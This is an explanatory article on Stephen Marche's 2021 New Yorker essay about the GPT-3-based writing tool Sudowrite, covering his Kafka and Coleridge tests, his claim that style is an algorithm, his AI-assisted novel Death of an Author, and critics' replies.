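# Stephen Marche's 2021 New Yorker essay on GPT-3 and writing, "The Computers Are Getting Better at Writing"

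## The 2021 essay and the GPT-3 tool it tested

"The Computers Are Getting Better at Writing" is an essay by the Canadian novelist and essayist Stephen Marche, published in The New Yorker in spring 2021. It is about Sudowrite, a commercial writing assistant for fiction that ran on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it generate text. Marche had the software continue Franz Kafka's novella *The Metamorphosis* and Samuel Taylor Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan". The results convinced him that literary style is a kind of algorithm and that every field that uses language would change. The description below draws on interviews and on works that discuss the essay, not on the essay's own text.

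Marche, born in 1976, holds a doctorate in early modern English drama from the University of Toronto and taught Renaissance drama in New York before leaving to write full time. He was sceptical when he first took up computer-made fiction. In 2012 he published an attack on the digital humanities, the study of literature by computer. He told the novelist and podcaster Joanna Penn (2023) that he grew fascinated with the field while criticising it.

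Marche's first experiment of this kind appeared in Wired in December 2017. According to Hammond and Brooke (2018), in *SciFiQ and "Twinkle, Twinkle"*, Marche asked them for rules for writing "the perfect science fiction story". They compared 50 stories he chose with about 1,000 other works of science fiction and 3,000 works of other fiction, and drew up 14 rules about theme, one of which called for an intense storm at night. They also built a program, SciFiQ, that scored his drafts against 24 targets, such as average sentence length and the number of adverbs per 100 words. Marche wrote that story himself and used the software to measure it, whereas GPT-3 produced sentences for him to judge.

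### How GPT-3 continues a text

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a continuation is the text the model produces to follow it. GPT-3 splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary has about 51,000 entries, according to the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who tested the model at length in June 2020. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

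This example uses made-up probabilities, and only three or four tokens can come next at each step. The prompt is "On the table lay a".

| Next token | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| key | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| bird | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| verdict | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Suppose the model draws "key", which had a probability of 0.30. The text is now "On the table lay a key", and the model computes new probabilities for the next token, say 0.40 for "and", 0.35 for a full stop and 0.25 for a comma. The chance of drawing "key" and then a full stop is 0.30 × 0.35, or about one in ten. The probability of a whole paragraph is the product of a hundred or more such factors, so a second run on the same prompt will usually give a different paragraph. Memorized text is the exception, because one token has nearly all the probability at each step.

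The last column of the table shows the effect of a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The lower the temperature, the more the software favours the most likely tokens. Gwern advises a high temperature for fiction, perhaps as high as 1, and a low one for questions with a single right answer.

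The model computes the probabilities using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced it. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages but also from two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. Typing a prompt does not change the parameters.

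Pasting in a page of Kafka therefore does not retrain GPT-3. The page changes the odds for the next token, as "key" did in the example, but it does not change the model itself. Retraining GPT-3 on one author would be fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, and OpenAI's service did not yet offer that in June 2020. Gwern argues that a long prompt acts somewhat like training while it lasts, since the model's intermediate calculations adapt to it. But GPT-3 can work with only 2,048 tokens at a time, very roughly 1,500 English words, and *The Metamorphosis* runs to about 20,000 words. Most of whatever GPT-3 could do with Kafka must have come from its original training.

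### Sudowrite in 2020 and 2021

Amit Gupta and James Yu, the founders of Sudowrite, had both left the technology business to write science fiction and belonged to the same writing group. In a 2021 interview on Joanna Penn's podcast, The Creative Penn, Gupta said they started work in August 2020. They had a usable version almost immediately, since the novelist Cory Doctorow wrote on his blog, Pluralistic (2020), on 13 August that he had been playing with it for a couple of weeks.

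In one of Doctorow's trials, which Boing Boing reproduced, he typed a sentence setting up an argument between two characters, Masha and Marcus, about whether programmers have a moral duty to keep their code from contributing to human rights abuses. He then wrote one line of dialogue for each, and Sudowrite generated nine more. The generated lines stay on the subject and sound like people arguing, and at one point Marcus calls Masha a "commie". They also contain small errors. In the line Doctorow wrote for him, Marcus says that wealthy white men are not the ones who suffer from cyberwarfare. Masha's generated reply agrees with him but contradicts his point by saying that the privileged are the first targets. Doctorow called the result "pretty impressive" and added that Sudowrite had not so far helped him write anything.

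By the time of Marche's essay, the product could describe a highlighted word through each of the five senses, suggest plot twists, and turn a scene summary into a rough draft. Its "wormhole" function was the closest to what Marche did. A user entered at least 100 words and pressed a button to get five alternative continuations, each a few paragraphs or less, and could press again for more. Gupta advised writers to treat all of the output as a rough first draft.

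Marche's essay led at least one independent reader, the blogger Frank Hecker, to test the tool. In *I wished that an AI could help me write about Madoka Magica*, Hecker (2021) gave the wormhole three paragraphs he had written about a Japanese animated series and ran it three times, each time keeping the continuation he liked best. The text was readable and mostly on topic, but it contained a misspelling, a reference to an "ex" whom Hecker could not place, and a reading list he had not asked for. He found it "more expressive than insightful", with no details from the series to support its claims. When he tried the summary function on an academic paper, the summary was several times as long as the paper.

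### The Kafka and Coleridge tests

The fullest account of the Kafka test is in *Kafkaesque Algorithms* (2025), an article in the journal *Humanities* from the German department at Reed College. Marche tried Sudowrite on short and longer excerpts from *The Metamorphosis*, and his essay printed two passages it generated. In one, Gregor Samsa, the salesman who wakes up as an insect, recalls the bugs his father used to bring him as a boy. The other continues the story past Kafka's ending and has "Mr. Samsa" thinking at length about the family's coming move. In *The Diamond Age arrives?*, a blog post about the essay, Stein mentions an alternate second paragraph for the novella, probably the passage about the bugs, and says Kafka could easily have written it and cut it.

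*Kafkaesque Algorithms* is sceptical of the test but finds it striking that the father is "his father" in the first passage and "Mr. Samsa" in the second. Kafka's original makes the same change once Gregor is dead and the narration can no longer follow his point of view. The match may simply come from the prompt, since Kafka's last pages use "Mr. Samsa" and a prompt taken from them would make that name a likely choice. The article also says that Sudowrite ran on a modified version of GPT-3, and asks whether such small samples could retrain a model in any meaningful way. They could not, because, as explained above, the modification, whatever it was, came before Marche pasted anything in.

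Marche had few doubts. "Brute computational power is why Sudowrite can write like Kafka," he wrote. Sudowrite's site has since used another line of his as an endorsement, which says the product "may well be a salvation" for writers who don't like writing.

The Coleridge test seems to have impressed Marche more. "Kubla Khan" has 54 lines, and by tradition Coleridge wrote it down after an opium dream in 1797 until he was interrupted. Marche asked Sudowrite to finish it. Carmine Starnino, writing in The Walrus in 2022, quotes two lines of the result, "The tumult ceased, the clouds were torn, / The moon resumed her solemn course". Both are regular four-beat lines, which Coleridge uses often in the poem. Starnino argues that GPT-3 cannot write real poetry, but he granted that readers new to the poem might struggle to tell where Coleridge ended and the computer began. Two years after the essay,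 Marche was still calling the test his "aha moment", and he told Penn that the ending was "completely believable".

Gwern had already tested GPT-3 on "Kubla Khan" in the summer of 2020, and the result got a cooler reception. He gave it the first five lines and began the sixth himself with the word "I", because GPT-3 had memorized the poem and would otherwise have recited it. The continuation repeated "sunless sea" from the prompt and put Coleridge himself in Xanadu. Bill Benzon, who has published a study of the poem's structure, discussed the result in New Savanna's *GPT-3 meets "Kubla Khan" and the results are interesting, but not encouraging* (2020). He found the verse crudely coherent but of little merit. He argued that Coleridge's poem leaps after line 36 from the landscape of Xanadu to a girl with a dulcimer, and that a program that works from one word to the next had no chance of making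 such a leap.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Marche wanted an ending, so he presumably pasted in all 54 lines, which would fit easily within GPT-3's limit. The prompt would then have contained the leap that worried Benzon, and the model only had to continue in a style it had been given at length, which is easier than building the poem up from its opening. The two tests also had different judges and used different software.

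### The tests as evidence

Marche, who has a doctorate in English literature, found the passages convincing. This shows that GPT-3 could, at least sometimes, imitate a famous style in a short passage well enough to satisfy a qualified reader. His examples don't show how often it could do so, because he chose which ones to print. Stein quotes him as saying of the Coleridge ending, "I selected the passage and pressed the button."

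Choosing among outputs can make GPT-3's writing look much better than its typical output. Gwern reckoned that once he had a good prompt, about one GPT-3 poem in five was worth showing to anyone, or perhaps one in three. (With the best version of GPT-2, the previous model, he had read 50 to 100 poems to find one.) At the lower rate, and assuming the outputs are independent, a button that returns five continuations will offer at least one good one about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and two presses raise that to 89%. A user could see four failures for every success and still end up with an excellent page. Marche's training makes this more likely, since he told Penn that knowing the history of style was what let him use these tools effectively. *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, a July 2020 post, was less selective. It printed the first five story openings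 from each of four prompts, good or bad, and reported that 4 of the 24 outputs had not been stories at all. Small changes to the prompt made a large difference to the quality.

The choice of texts also helped the software. Brown and colleagues do not list the books in GPT-3's training data, but Gwern's trouble with recitation leaves little doubt that "Kubla Khan" was included. *The Metamorphosis* is so famous that it was very probably there too, along with a great deal of writing about it. Neither work has any text after its ending for the model to recite, but the model had years of other people's quotation, imitation and commentary to draw on. A living novelist with two books out would have been a harder test. The Kafka passages were also in English, so the style being imitated was partly a translator's.

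None of the accounts mentions readers who judged the passages without knowing where they came from. OpenAI had run such a test on news articles, and Brown and colleagues report that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's from human ones, but news articles are very different from Kafka's fiction. Wired had tried something similar with Marche's own 2017 story, asking two prominent literary editors for their opinion, supposedly without telling them who or what had written it. Hammond and Brooke did not believe that the test was blind, because one editor's main complaint was that the story "doesn't sound human", which they thought an unusual thing to say unless somebody had mentioned a computer.

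## Marche's view of style, authorship and the writer's job

### Style as an algorithm

Marche based a theory of style on the Kafka and Coleridge tests. "Already, what GPT-3 shows is that literary style is an algorithm," he wrote, in a passage that *Kafkaesque Algorithms* quotes. He defined an algorithm as a complex series of instructions, and argued that a page of Kafka doesn't look like mathematics because nobody can hold 175 billion parameters in mind at once.

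This view is more plausible than it may sound. Readers can recognize Kafka in a passage they have never seen, so his prose must have regularities. These can in principle be stated as a rule about which words are likely to follow which. In a 2022 essay for Literary Hub, Marche described AI as able to "convert any given authorial corpus into logarithmic probability". GPT-3 applies such a rule, and its output satisfied him. The size of the rule would also explain why critics have never written one down. The rules and targets from Marche's 2017 experiment were enough to score his sentences but far from enough to write them.

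If "is an algorithm" means that some procedure can produce prose in Kafka's manner, the tests support the claim, at least for short passages. They don't show that Kafka followed that procedure. A calculator and a schoolchild both get 144 for 12 times 12, but by different methods. We also learn little about Kafka in particular from the figure of 175 billion, because the same parameters are used for news articles, recipes and Coleridge. Computing power only partly explains the imitation, since OpenAI also needed the texts.

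Marche went further in *The College Essay Is Dead* (The Atlantic, 2022), where he argued that a machine taught to write like Coleridge must be able to tell us something about how Coleridge wrote. He also expected language models to settle disputes over authorship and fill gaps in damaged texts. Attribution seems the most plausible of these uses, because it only requires comparing probabilities. A scholar could train one model on each candidate author and see which gives the disputed text the highest probability. Explaining how Coleridge wrote is harder because, on Marche's own premise, no one can hold the algorithm in their head, so a scholar couldn't learn Coleridge's method just by reading it.

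### Who wrote the new lines

Marche asked who had written the continuation of "Kubla Khan". In a passage that Stein quotes, he offered three candidates: Coleridge, because he "articulated the pathways of its manufacture"; Marche himself, because he selected the passage and pressed the button; and "the entire corpus of human language processed through GPT-3".

Each of the three candidates for authorship supplied something the others could not. Coleridge supplied the poem and its style, and the corpus gave GPT-3 its English. Marche's contribution looks the smallest, since anyone could have pressed the button, but only he wanted an ending to "Kubla Khan" and decided that this one would do. He has the best claim if authorship means intending a work and answering for it, but almost none if it means finding the words. The list of candidates leaves out the people who built GPT-3 and Sudowrite.

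In 2021 Marche left open which of the candidates was the author, but a year later he leaned towards saying it was not him. He had made a short piece called "Autotuned Love Story" by having models imitate Dickens, Chekhov, Hemingway and others, keeping the sentences he liked and feeding them to Sudowrite. "I built it but it's not my love story," he wrote in Literary Hub. He argued there that creative AI recombines other people's identities and does not express a self.

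### Every field that uses language

Marche predicted that the change would reach well beyond literature. He called it "vertiginous", as The Millions quotes him, and told readers that if their field "uses language, it is about to be transformed".

Marche developed the argument that June in *The Imitation of Consciousness*, an essay for Literary Hub. His example is a businesswoman telling her staff about a change in shipping rules. She types one sentence of instructions, picks "urgent" and "friendly" from a menu of styles, checks the result and sends it. A job that might have taken an afternoon takes a few minutes. Correct spelling stopped being a sign of education once people had spellcheckers, and Marche expected good style to stop being one too. A well-written memo would show that the sender knew how to use the software. Readers would look past the wording to what the sender meant, and originality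 would become a matter of "not expression but intention".

He didn't think this would make communication trivial, since the whole game of poker comes out of three moves (fold, call and raise). He also pointed out that much official language already has no thought behind it, such as the assurance that "you are one of our most valued customers", and that lawyers already work largely with prefabricated text. These are good examples, but they are all of routine writing, where people don't much mind who chose the words. They give less support to the claim that every field will be transformed, because that includes work where people care who wrote it.

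Marche also compared language to chess. He argued that after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, chess became a game of correct and incorrect decisions instead of an expression of style and vision, and that the same moment had now come for language. But a computer's chess move can turn out to be correct because the game has a winner, and writing has no comparable test of whether a paragraph is right.

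In *The College Essay Is Dead*, written a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marche guessed that academia would need ten years to face the new reality: two for students to work out the technology, three for professors to notice, and five for administrators to decide what to do.

### Gupta's writer as editor

The most reassuring idea in the 2021 essay comes from Amit Gupta, Sudowrite's co-founder, who told Marche that such software makes the writer almost an editor. The writer uses taste to judge what the machine produces and is spared what Gupta called the "low-level work" of producing one word after another. He also expected later versions to help people carry out ideas they could not easily carry out alone. Gupta had a product to sell, but he also wrote fiction, and his argument is serious. Writers already spend much of their time rejecting sentences, and on this view it matters little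 whether they or a machine produced them.

Marche's ending is much darker than the view that AI is a tool for writers and won't replace them. He returns to *The Metamorphosis*, where Gregor undergoes "a miracle that is at once a revelation and a catastrophe", and concludes that the human entity is changing again "in a way that is both magical and degrading". People don't usually describe tools that way. *Kafkaesque Algorithms* takes the catastrophe to be the arrival of programs that can write like Kafka, and it is hard to read the lines any other way.

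Marche's June essay, *The Imitation of Consciousness*, has the same mood. He wrote that two assumptions were about to be shattered: that language is a human property and that it is evidence of consciousness. He thought "horror mingled with wonder" was an appropriate response. He did call Sudowrite a tool in passing, and he thought fears of a sentient machine were misplaced. He also argued that human beings are changeable while algorithms are fixed instructions. He could not see how to turn one into the other, though he allowed that the limit might lie in his own thinking. So in 2021 Marche thought that machines could take over style without having a mind, and he found this alarming. Gupta held the more comfortable view that the writer simply moves up to editor. Marche came round to something like it in 2023, after using the software to write a book.

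### Death of an Author

In January 2023 Jacob Weisberg, the chief executive of the audio publisher Pushkin Industries, asked Marche to produce a novel written by AI. Marche described the job that May in another Atlantic essay, *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (2023). The book had to be about 25,000 words long, 95% computer-generated and excellent. The result was *Death of an Author*, a murder mystery in which a famous Canadian novelist, Peggy Firmin, is shot on a bridge in Toronto and a professor falls under suspicion.

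Marche first worked out the plot without a computer, while skating with his daughter and walking with his son, and took copious notes. He then gave ChatGPT instructions for one block of text at a time, such as a Toronto Star article reporting that Firmin had been murdered on a certain date with no witnesses. The instructions could be very detailed. He told Penn that he would specify the mix of simple and complex sentences, add five or six adjectives describing the style, and list the facts to include.

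Marche pasted each block of text into Sudowrite and reshaped it with the program's buttons. He told Sudowrite to make almost every passage more active or more conversational, and sometimes more like Hemingway. He used a third program, from the Canadian company Cohere, for striking imagery. For example, he asked it for a simile about the smell of coffee, showed it other descriptions of the smell, and refreshed the screen until he got one he liked: "The smell of coffee was like fog burning off a field." He credits Cohere with all the best lines in the book.

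Some of what Marche learned from the work did not fit easily with his 2021 theory. He wanted prose like Raymond Chandler's, but asking for Chandler by name produced what he called a "tepid, banal rip-off", in which Peggy Firmin "had taken her last breath in this city of lost souls". He had more success asking ChatGPT for a murder scene in the style of Chinese nature poetry, then having Sudowrite make it active, then conversational, then like Hemingway. He could not get the style of Jim Thompson, his favourite crime writer, at all, and put this down to his own inability to explain it to the machine. GPT-4, the more advanced model available to paying users, made very little difference.

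The largest change in Marche's position is that in 2023 he credited the book's quality chiefly to his own knowledge of what good writing looks like. If brute computational power mattered most, the better model should have helped more. A difference in method may explain part of this change. In 2021 he had shown GPT-3 pages of Kafka, whereas in 2023 he mostly described the style he wanted, which is a poor way to convey something too complex for a mind to hold. With Cohere he went back to giving examples, around 15 at a time by his account to Penn, and he liked those results best, which fits the 2021 theory quite well.

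### The 95% figure and the claim to be the creator

The figure of 95% started as a condition of the commission. On its page for *Death of an Author* (2023), Pushkin Industries repeated it as a result, crediting AI with 95% of the book and Marche, "who skillfully crafted the story outline and machine prompts", with 5%. If the figure counts words, Marche wrote about 1,250 of the 25,000, and his outline and prompts aren't included. As a measure of his share of the work, 5% is far too low. The Indian magazine Open noted in *The Demon in the Machine* that ChatGPT could produce only about 600 words at a time, so the book needed at least 40 separate pieces, which Marche had to plan, order and join.

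Marche gave a firmer answer to the authorship question than he had in 2021, though not a simple one. He at first wanted to publish under his own name, since nobody credits a photograph to the camera. He then decided that the comparison was imprecise and that to say he wrote the book "would be inaccurate as a matter of fact". He held that he was legally its author but that a machine had written it on his instructions. ChatGPT supplied the pseudonym Aidan Marchine, a blend of "Marche" and "machine". He made a stronger claim to Penn, saying that he was the work's creator and had a moral right to it because no one else could or would have made it. In effect, he claimed to have made the book but not to have written its sentences. Of his three candidates for author from 2021, he had chosen the person who pressed the button, although he had done much more than that to make the book.

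### What the reviewers made of it

Reviews of *Death of an Author* were kinder than might be expected for an AI novel. Wired's review, *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, called the book "the best example yet" of what a writer could do with a program like ChatGPT. According to Open, the Wired review also put the prose closer to Dan Brown's than to a prize-winner's, and New Scientist's reviewer found it plodding. Dwight Garner, in a New York Times review reprinted by the NZ Herald, called the book "arguably the first halfway readable AI novel", but wrote that most of it had "the crabwise gait of a Wikipedia entry" and that it left him feeling hollow.

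Garner accepted Marche's argument that the writers with the best taste and the most knowledge would get the best work out of these programs. But he judged the book's figurative language "hit-and-mostly-miss", and his example was the simile about coffee and fog, which Marche had picked out in The Atlantic as a success. So even if taste is the skill that matters, a writer with a doctorate and a good ear can choose a line that a professional critic thinks is bad.

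The complaint about originality concerns the book's plot, which was Marche's contribution rather than the machine's. The Varsity's *The robot written whodunit set on the St George campus* (2023) traces much of the plot to a Sherlock Holmes story, "The Problem of Thor Bridge", and New Scientist's reviewer made a similar point about the final twist. The borrowing seems deliberate, since the detective, Gus Dupin, has the same surname as Edgar Allan Poe's detective, and the billionaire, Neil Gibson, shares his name with the magnate in the Holmes story.

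The book is fair evidence that a skilled writer could produce a readable novella with the software of early 2023. It is weaker evidence that the skill made the difference, because nobody without Marche's training tried to produce the same book with the same programs. Marche compared it with the AI-generated titles then on sale on Amazon, which he considered much worse, but their makers presumably put in much less effort.

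### From catastrophe to disruptive tool

By the time the book came out, Marche had settled on comparing the writer's new job to that of a hip-hop producer, who need not play the drums but has to know the whole history of beats and hooks. He first used the comparison in Literary Hub in 2022, and it became the main argument of *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop*. It goes further than Gupta's comparison to an editor, who improves a text that somebody hands over, because a producer also has to know what to look for and where to find it. When DJ Kool Herc isolated a funk beat at a Bronx party in 1973 and played it over and over, Marche argued, he was being as derivative as possible while inventing something new. AI might do the same for a culture already stuck on repetition, in which each of the ten highest-grossing films of 2022 was a sequel or a reboot.

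The 2022 version came with a rule that artists should not use AI to make art that people could make without it. *Death of an Author* breaks this rule, since people already write murder mysteries without AI. Marche more or less admitted this to Penn, saying that the art form was still at its "cannibalization stage" and that nobody yet knew what it was for.

In that interview he also said that AI was "just another tool", that it would not replace anyone, and that it would turn out to be neither as frightening nor as "crazily transformative" as people thought. He expected it to replace only "rote linguistic tasks" such as letters of recommendation. In the 2021 essay he had told people in every field that uses language to expect a transformation, though readers might wrongly attribute the interview's view to it. In The Atlantic he tried to keep both views, writing that creative AI would change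 everything and also change nothing.

In *I wrote a novel using AI. Writers must accept artificial intelligence*, published in The Guardian on 2 April 2026, Marche still calls AI a tool, but now a "disruptive" one. He writes that AI is neither an apocalypse nor the answer to everything, and according to the full headline, writers are as valuable as ever. Yet he reports that "mastery of style, the laborious gift of the skilled writer, is being automated". This repeats his 2021 thesis, but he now presents it as a fact about people's work. He held the same view in 2022, when he wrote that a personal style, which can take a lifetime to master, "can simply be programmed".

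He can believe this and still tell writers that they matter without contradicting himself, provided that producing good prose and recognizing it are separate skills. Marche told Penn that great writers differ from good ones in what they cut, and in 2023 he argued that working with AI takes more understanding of style, not less. But his own understanding came from years of writing and from a doctorate that made him read the major works of English literature from 900 AD onwards. In 2026 he observes that machines are taking over the emails, memos and student essays that once trained writers sentence by sentence. Young writers will therefore get much less practice, though they can still do the reading.

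## The objections from critics and scholars

Jake Fraser, who wrote *Kafkaesque Algorithms*, and the blogger Gabe Stein discuss Marche's essay directly. Most of the other critics below discuss AI and writing in general, but their arguments also apply to his claims.

### Kafka and the Kafkaesque

Fraser objects that these programs reproduce what people say about Kafka, which is far from Kafka's own prose. His main evidence is a different experiment from Marche's, in which an anonymous team used GPT-4 in 2023 to write three "missing chapters" for *The Trial*, Kafka's unfinished novel about Josef K., a bank official prosecuted by a mysterious court that does not name the charge. The Kafka AI Project's *Franz Kafka's The Trial* prints the new chapters with instructions for where to insert them.

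Fraser examines the third chapter, in which K. leaves a cathedral and feels the court seeping into the city around him. He finds the adjectives didactic, the metaphors predictable and the sentences repetitive. K. finally realizes that the trial took place inside his own mind and feels better, whereas in Kafka's next chapter two men take him to a quarry and kill him "like a dog". Fraser writes that the third chapter reads as if its author had heard a great deal about Kafka but never read him.

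The rest of the edition supports his criticism. The first new chapter uses "enigmatic" five times and "labyrinth" or "labyrinthine" four times. In the second, K. asks some officials how the court works, and one tells him they are all "cogs in a vast machine", which sounds like a student essay on the novel. The Kafka AI Project also gets the book wrong. Its chapter list leaves out the court painter, Titorelli. It also puts the cathedral scene seventh of ten, rather than ninth as in Max Brod's edition, which was the standard for decades, so K. leaves the cathedral two chapters after he enters it.

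Fraser blames the training data. One author's works are far too little to train a language model, so the model also learns from what that author's readers wrote, and from what their readers wrote. For Kafka, this includes a huge amount of loose talk about nightmares and bureaucracy.

Marche could fairly reply that his own test was different. He gave the software pages of Kafka to continue, whereas the Kafka AI team may have mainly described the chapters it wanted. If so, it would have run into the problem Marche had in 2023, when he asked for Raymond Chandler by name and got a bad pastiche. Fraser also suspects, from hints by the project's Reddit account, that the project was a satire on the word "Kafkaesque". If he is right, the team had little reason to remove the clichés, and the chapters are poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do. Fraser later writes as if he had shown the same fault in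 both experiments, but he sets the Sudowrite passages aside as "relatively short", and his one specific remark about them, on the change from "his father" to "Mr. Samsa", is favourable.

Fraser doesn't claim that the problem is permanent. He mentions a thought experiment by the scholar Kurt Beals about a model trained on the German of Kafka's Prague and then fine-tuned on the writers Kafka felt closest to. Fraser accepts that something like it might work.

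In a passage quoted in *Poetry and the digital simulacrum of mind* (2023), Carmine Starnino describes readers as easily won over by lofty rhetoric and "feelingful murk", which a program can produce without much trouble. "Kubla Khan" has plenty of both, so it may have been an easy poem to continue convincingly. But Starnino concedes that if this is what people mean by rivalling human poets, AI may already have done it.

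### Imitating a style and explaining it

Marche moved quickly from "a program can write like Kafka" to "Kafka's style is an algorithm". Fraser tests this step by comparing GPT-4 with a much older program. In 1959 Theo Lutz, of the computer centre at Stuttgart's technical university, had a Zuse Z22 computer randomly combine 16 nouns and 16 adjectives from Kafka's novel *The Castle*. *Stochastic texts* (Lutz, 1959) describes the program. Every sentence had the form "a castle is free" and began with "a", "every", "no" or "not every", so there were 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 equally likely sentences. The computer printed them in pairs, with a full stop between the two sentences five times in eight, and "and", "or" or "therefore" one time in eight each. The published selection begins "Not every look is near. No village is late."

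The output of Lutz's program is easy to explain. The chance of "A castle is free and every farmer is far" is 1/1,024 × 1/1,024 × 1/8, or about one in 8.4 million. The program needed only about 50 instructions, and *Re-enactment of the "Stochastic Texts" by Theo Lutz* (Bernhart, Krause and Hildenbrandt) describes how a team reproduced the experiment in 2022 on another computer of the period. The vocabulary sounds like Kafka, but nobody would take the output for a page of *The Castle*. Schlesinger (2020) points out in *Kafka stochastisch* that Lutz never said how he chose the words.

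Lutz also suggested that the computer could store a probability for each pairing of noun and adjective, and that a second program could raise the probabilities of pairings found to be "meaningful", so that the machine "learned". Training adjusts a language model's probabilities in a similar way, but on a vastly larger scale. GPT-3's probabilities are as exact as Lutz's but much harder to explain, because the reasons for them are spread across billions of parameters. Fraser describes this as a paradox: the algorithms we can explain don't produce output that resembles Kafka, and we struggle to explain the ones that do. He thinks even a flawless "KafkAI" would be of only marginal use to Kafka scholars, like a native speaker who can't state the rules of the language. Marche's hope of learning from a machine how Coleridge wrote faces the same difficulty.

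Fraser concedes that Kafka may have followed procedures of his own. His example is "The Excursion into the Mountains", a very short piece from 1912. The narrator complains that nobody is helping him, and repeats the word "nobody" until it becomes a party of Nobodies in tail coats, setting off arm in arm for the mountains. Fraser finds three principles in the piece. The story develops without a plan, each sentence builds on the one before, and the text keeps describing its own writing (the jostling Nobodies are also letters on a page). He doesn't think anyone could state these principles precisely enough to program them.

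This helps Marche more than Fraser admits. GPT-3 also adds to a text step by step and uses its last output as its next input, so it shares the first two principles, at least roughly. But anyone who rereads a sentence before writing the next does the same, and that alone doesn't make a writer sound like Kafka. The GPT-4 chapters lack the third principle. Kafka's K. considers writing an account of his whole life for the court, and Fraser finds nothing comparable in the machine's version. He uses that absence as his first clue to how Kafka's prose works. Marche could fairly say that a scholar learned something about Kafka from a machine's failure to imitate him.

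Humans and language models learn in different ways. The New Republic's *AI and the End of the Human Writer* remarks that no infant consumed 300 billion words before saying "Mama". Reading that many would take a person about 2,300 years at 250 words a minute, day and night. But the same article discusses Dennis Yi Tenen, a professor of English at Columbia, who argues that people also make new art by imitating one another, with help from dictionaries, style guides and other tools.

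Meghan O'Gieblyn goes further in her essay *Babel* (2021), asking how much of what she writes is "essentially autocomplete". She tried writing under hypnosis and later found that one of her phrases came straight from *Lolita* and another inverted a line by Ezra Pound. Coleridge's preface to "Kubla Khan" supports this view, describing the lines as coming to him without conscious effort. The best answer is a reader's comment on a blog post about *Babel*, which argues that a process can be automatic, needing no conscious input, without being machine-like. The commenter says his own unconscious mind solves cryptic crosswords. O'Gieblyn's evidence weakens the claim that writers always know what they are doing, but it doesn't show that they write the way GPT-3 does.

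### What the parameter count explains

Marche tied the quality of the imitation to computing power and to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. A year later, research at DeepMind showed that the number of parameters is a poor guide to quality. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their methods was to fit the results to a formula for a model's average error in predicting the next token:

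L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants estimated from the results. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term, and adding training tokens shrinks only the last. For a given amount of computing, the best plan was to increase both at about the same rate. Developers had mostly been building bigger models while still training them on about 300 billion tokens.

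To test this, the team built Chinchilla with the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
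| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-3 as "undertrained". It adds that developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run.

Chinchilla's results weaken Marche's point about parameter count more than his phrase "brute computational power," because Chinchilla took as much computing to train as Gopher and, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, nearly twice as much as GPT-3. MMLU also doesn't test literary style. The closest test in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper measures how well the models predict words in a large collection of texts that includes old books. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in every category, but the paper warns that some of those texts may have been in the training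 data, which would favor Chinchilla because it was trained on more data.

The term E in the formula, which also matters for Marche's theory, is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect model, because a text can nearly always continue in more than one way. A style learned this way is a set of probabilities, which his 2021 definition, "a complex series of instructions", does not describe very well. His 2022 phrase, "logarithmic probability", came closer.

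### One word after another

Gupta called producing one word after another "low-level work" that a machine could take over. Fraser replies with "Poseidon", a short piece in which Kafka turns the god of the sea into an office worker. Poseidon sits on the ocean floor doing calculations. He could leave more of them to his assistants, but takes the job so seriously that he redoes them all himself. The rumour that he spends his time riding the waves with a trident annoys him most. He has hardly seen the sea, and hopes to fit in a quick tour just before the end of the world.

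Gupta would presumably advise Poseidon to buy a calculator. Fraser considers and rejects this reading, along with the more common one in which the god is a victim of bureaucracy. Poseidon grumbles, but the thought of any other job makes him feel sick. Fraser, whose article ends with the line "One must imagine Poseidon happy," sees him as a portrait of the modern writer, who keeps working out of duty, and even with some pleasure, though the work may look obsolete to everyone else.

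This explains why Kafka wouldn't have wanted Sudowrite, but it gives other writers no reason to refuse it, since Fraser presents the duty as personal. Fraser's account of how Kafka wrote is a stronger argument against using it. According to Brod, Kafka said that one must write as if in a dark tunnel, without knowing how the characters will develop, and the manuscripts suggest that he rarely worked from a plan. If a writer finds the next idea by writing the last sentence, then letting a program write the sentences also means giving up much of the invention.

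John Warner, a Chicago Tribune columnist who taught writing for many years, applies a similar argument to everyone. "Generating syntax is not the same thing as writing," he says in his 2025 book *More Than Words* (quoted in Seng's 2025 review). Warner argues that writing both expresses an idea and explores it, and that the idea may change as the writer tries to put it into words. One of his examples, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, is a condolence statement that Vanderbilt University staff wrote with ChatGPT after a 2023 mass shooting at another university. The example suits his argument because a condolence is meant to show that somebody has thought about the dead.

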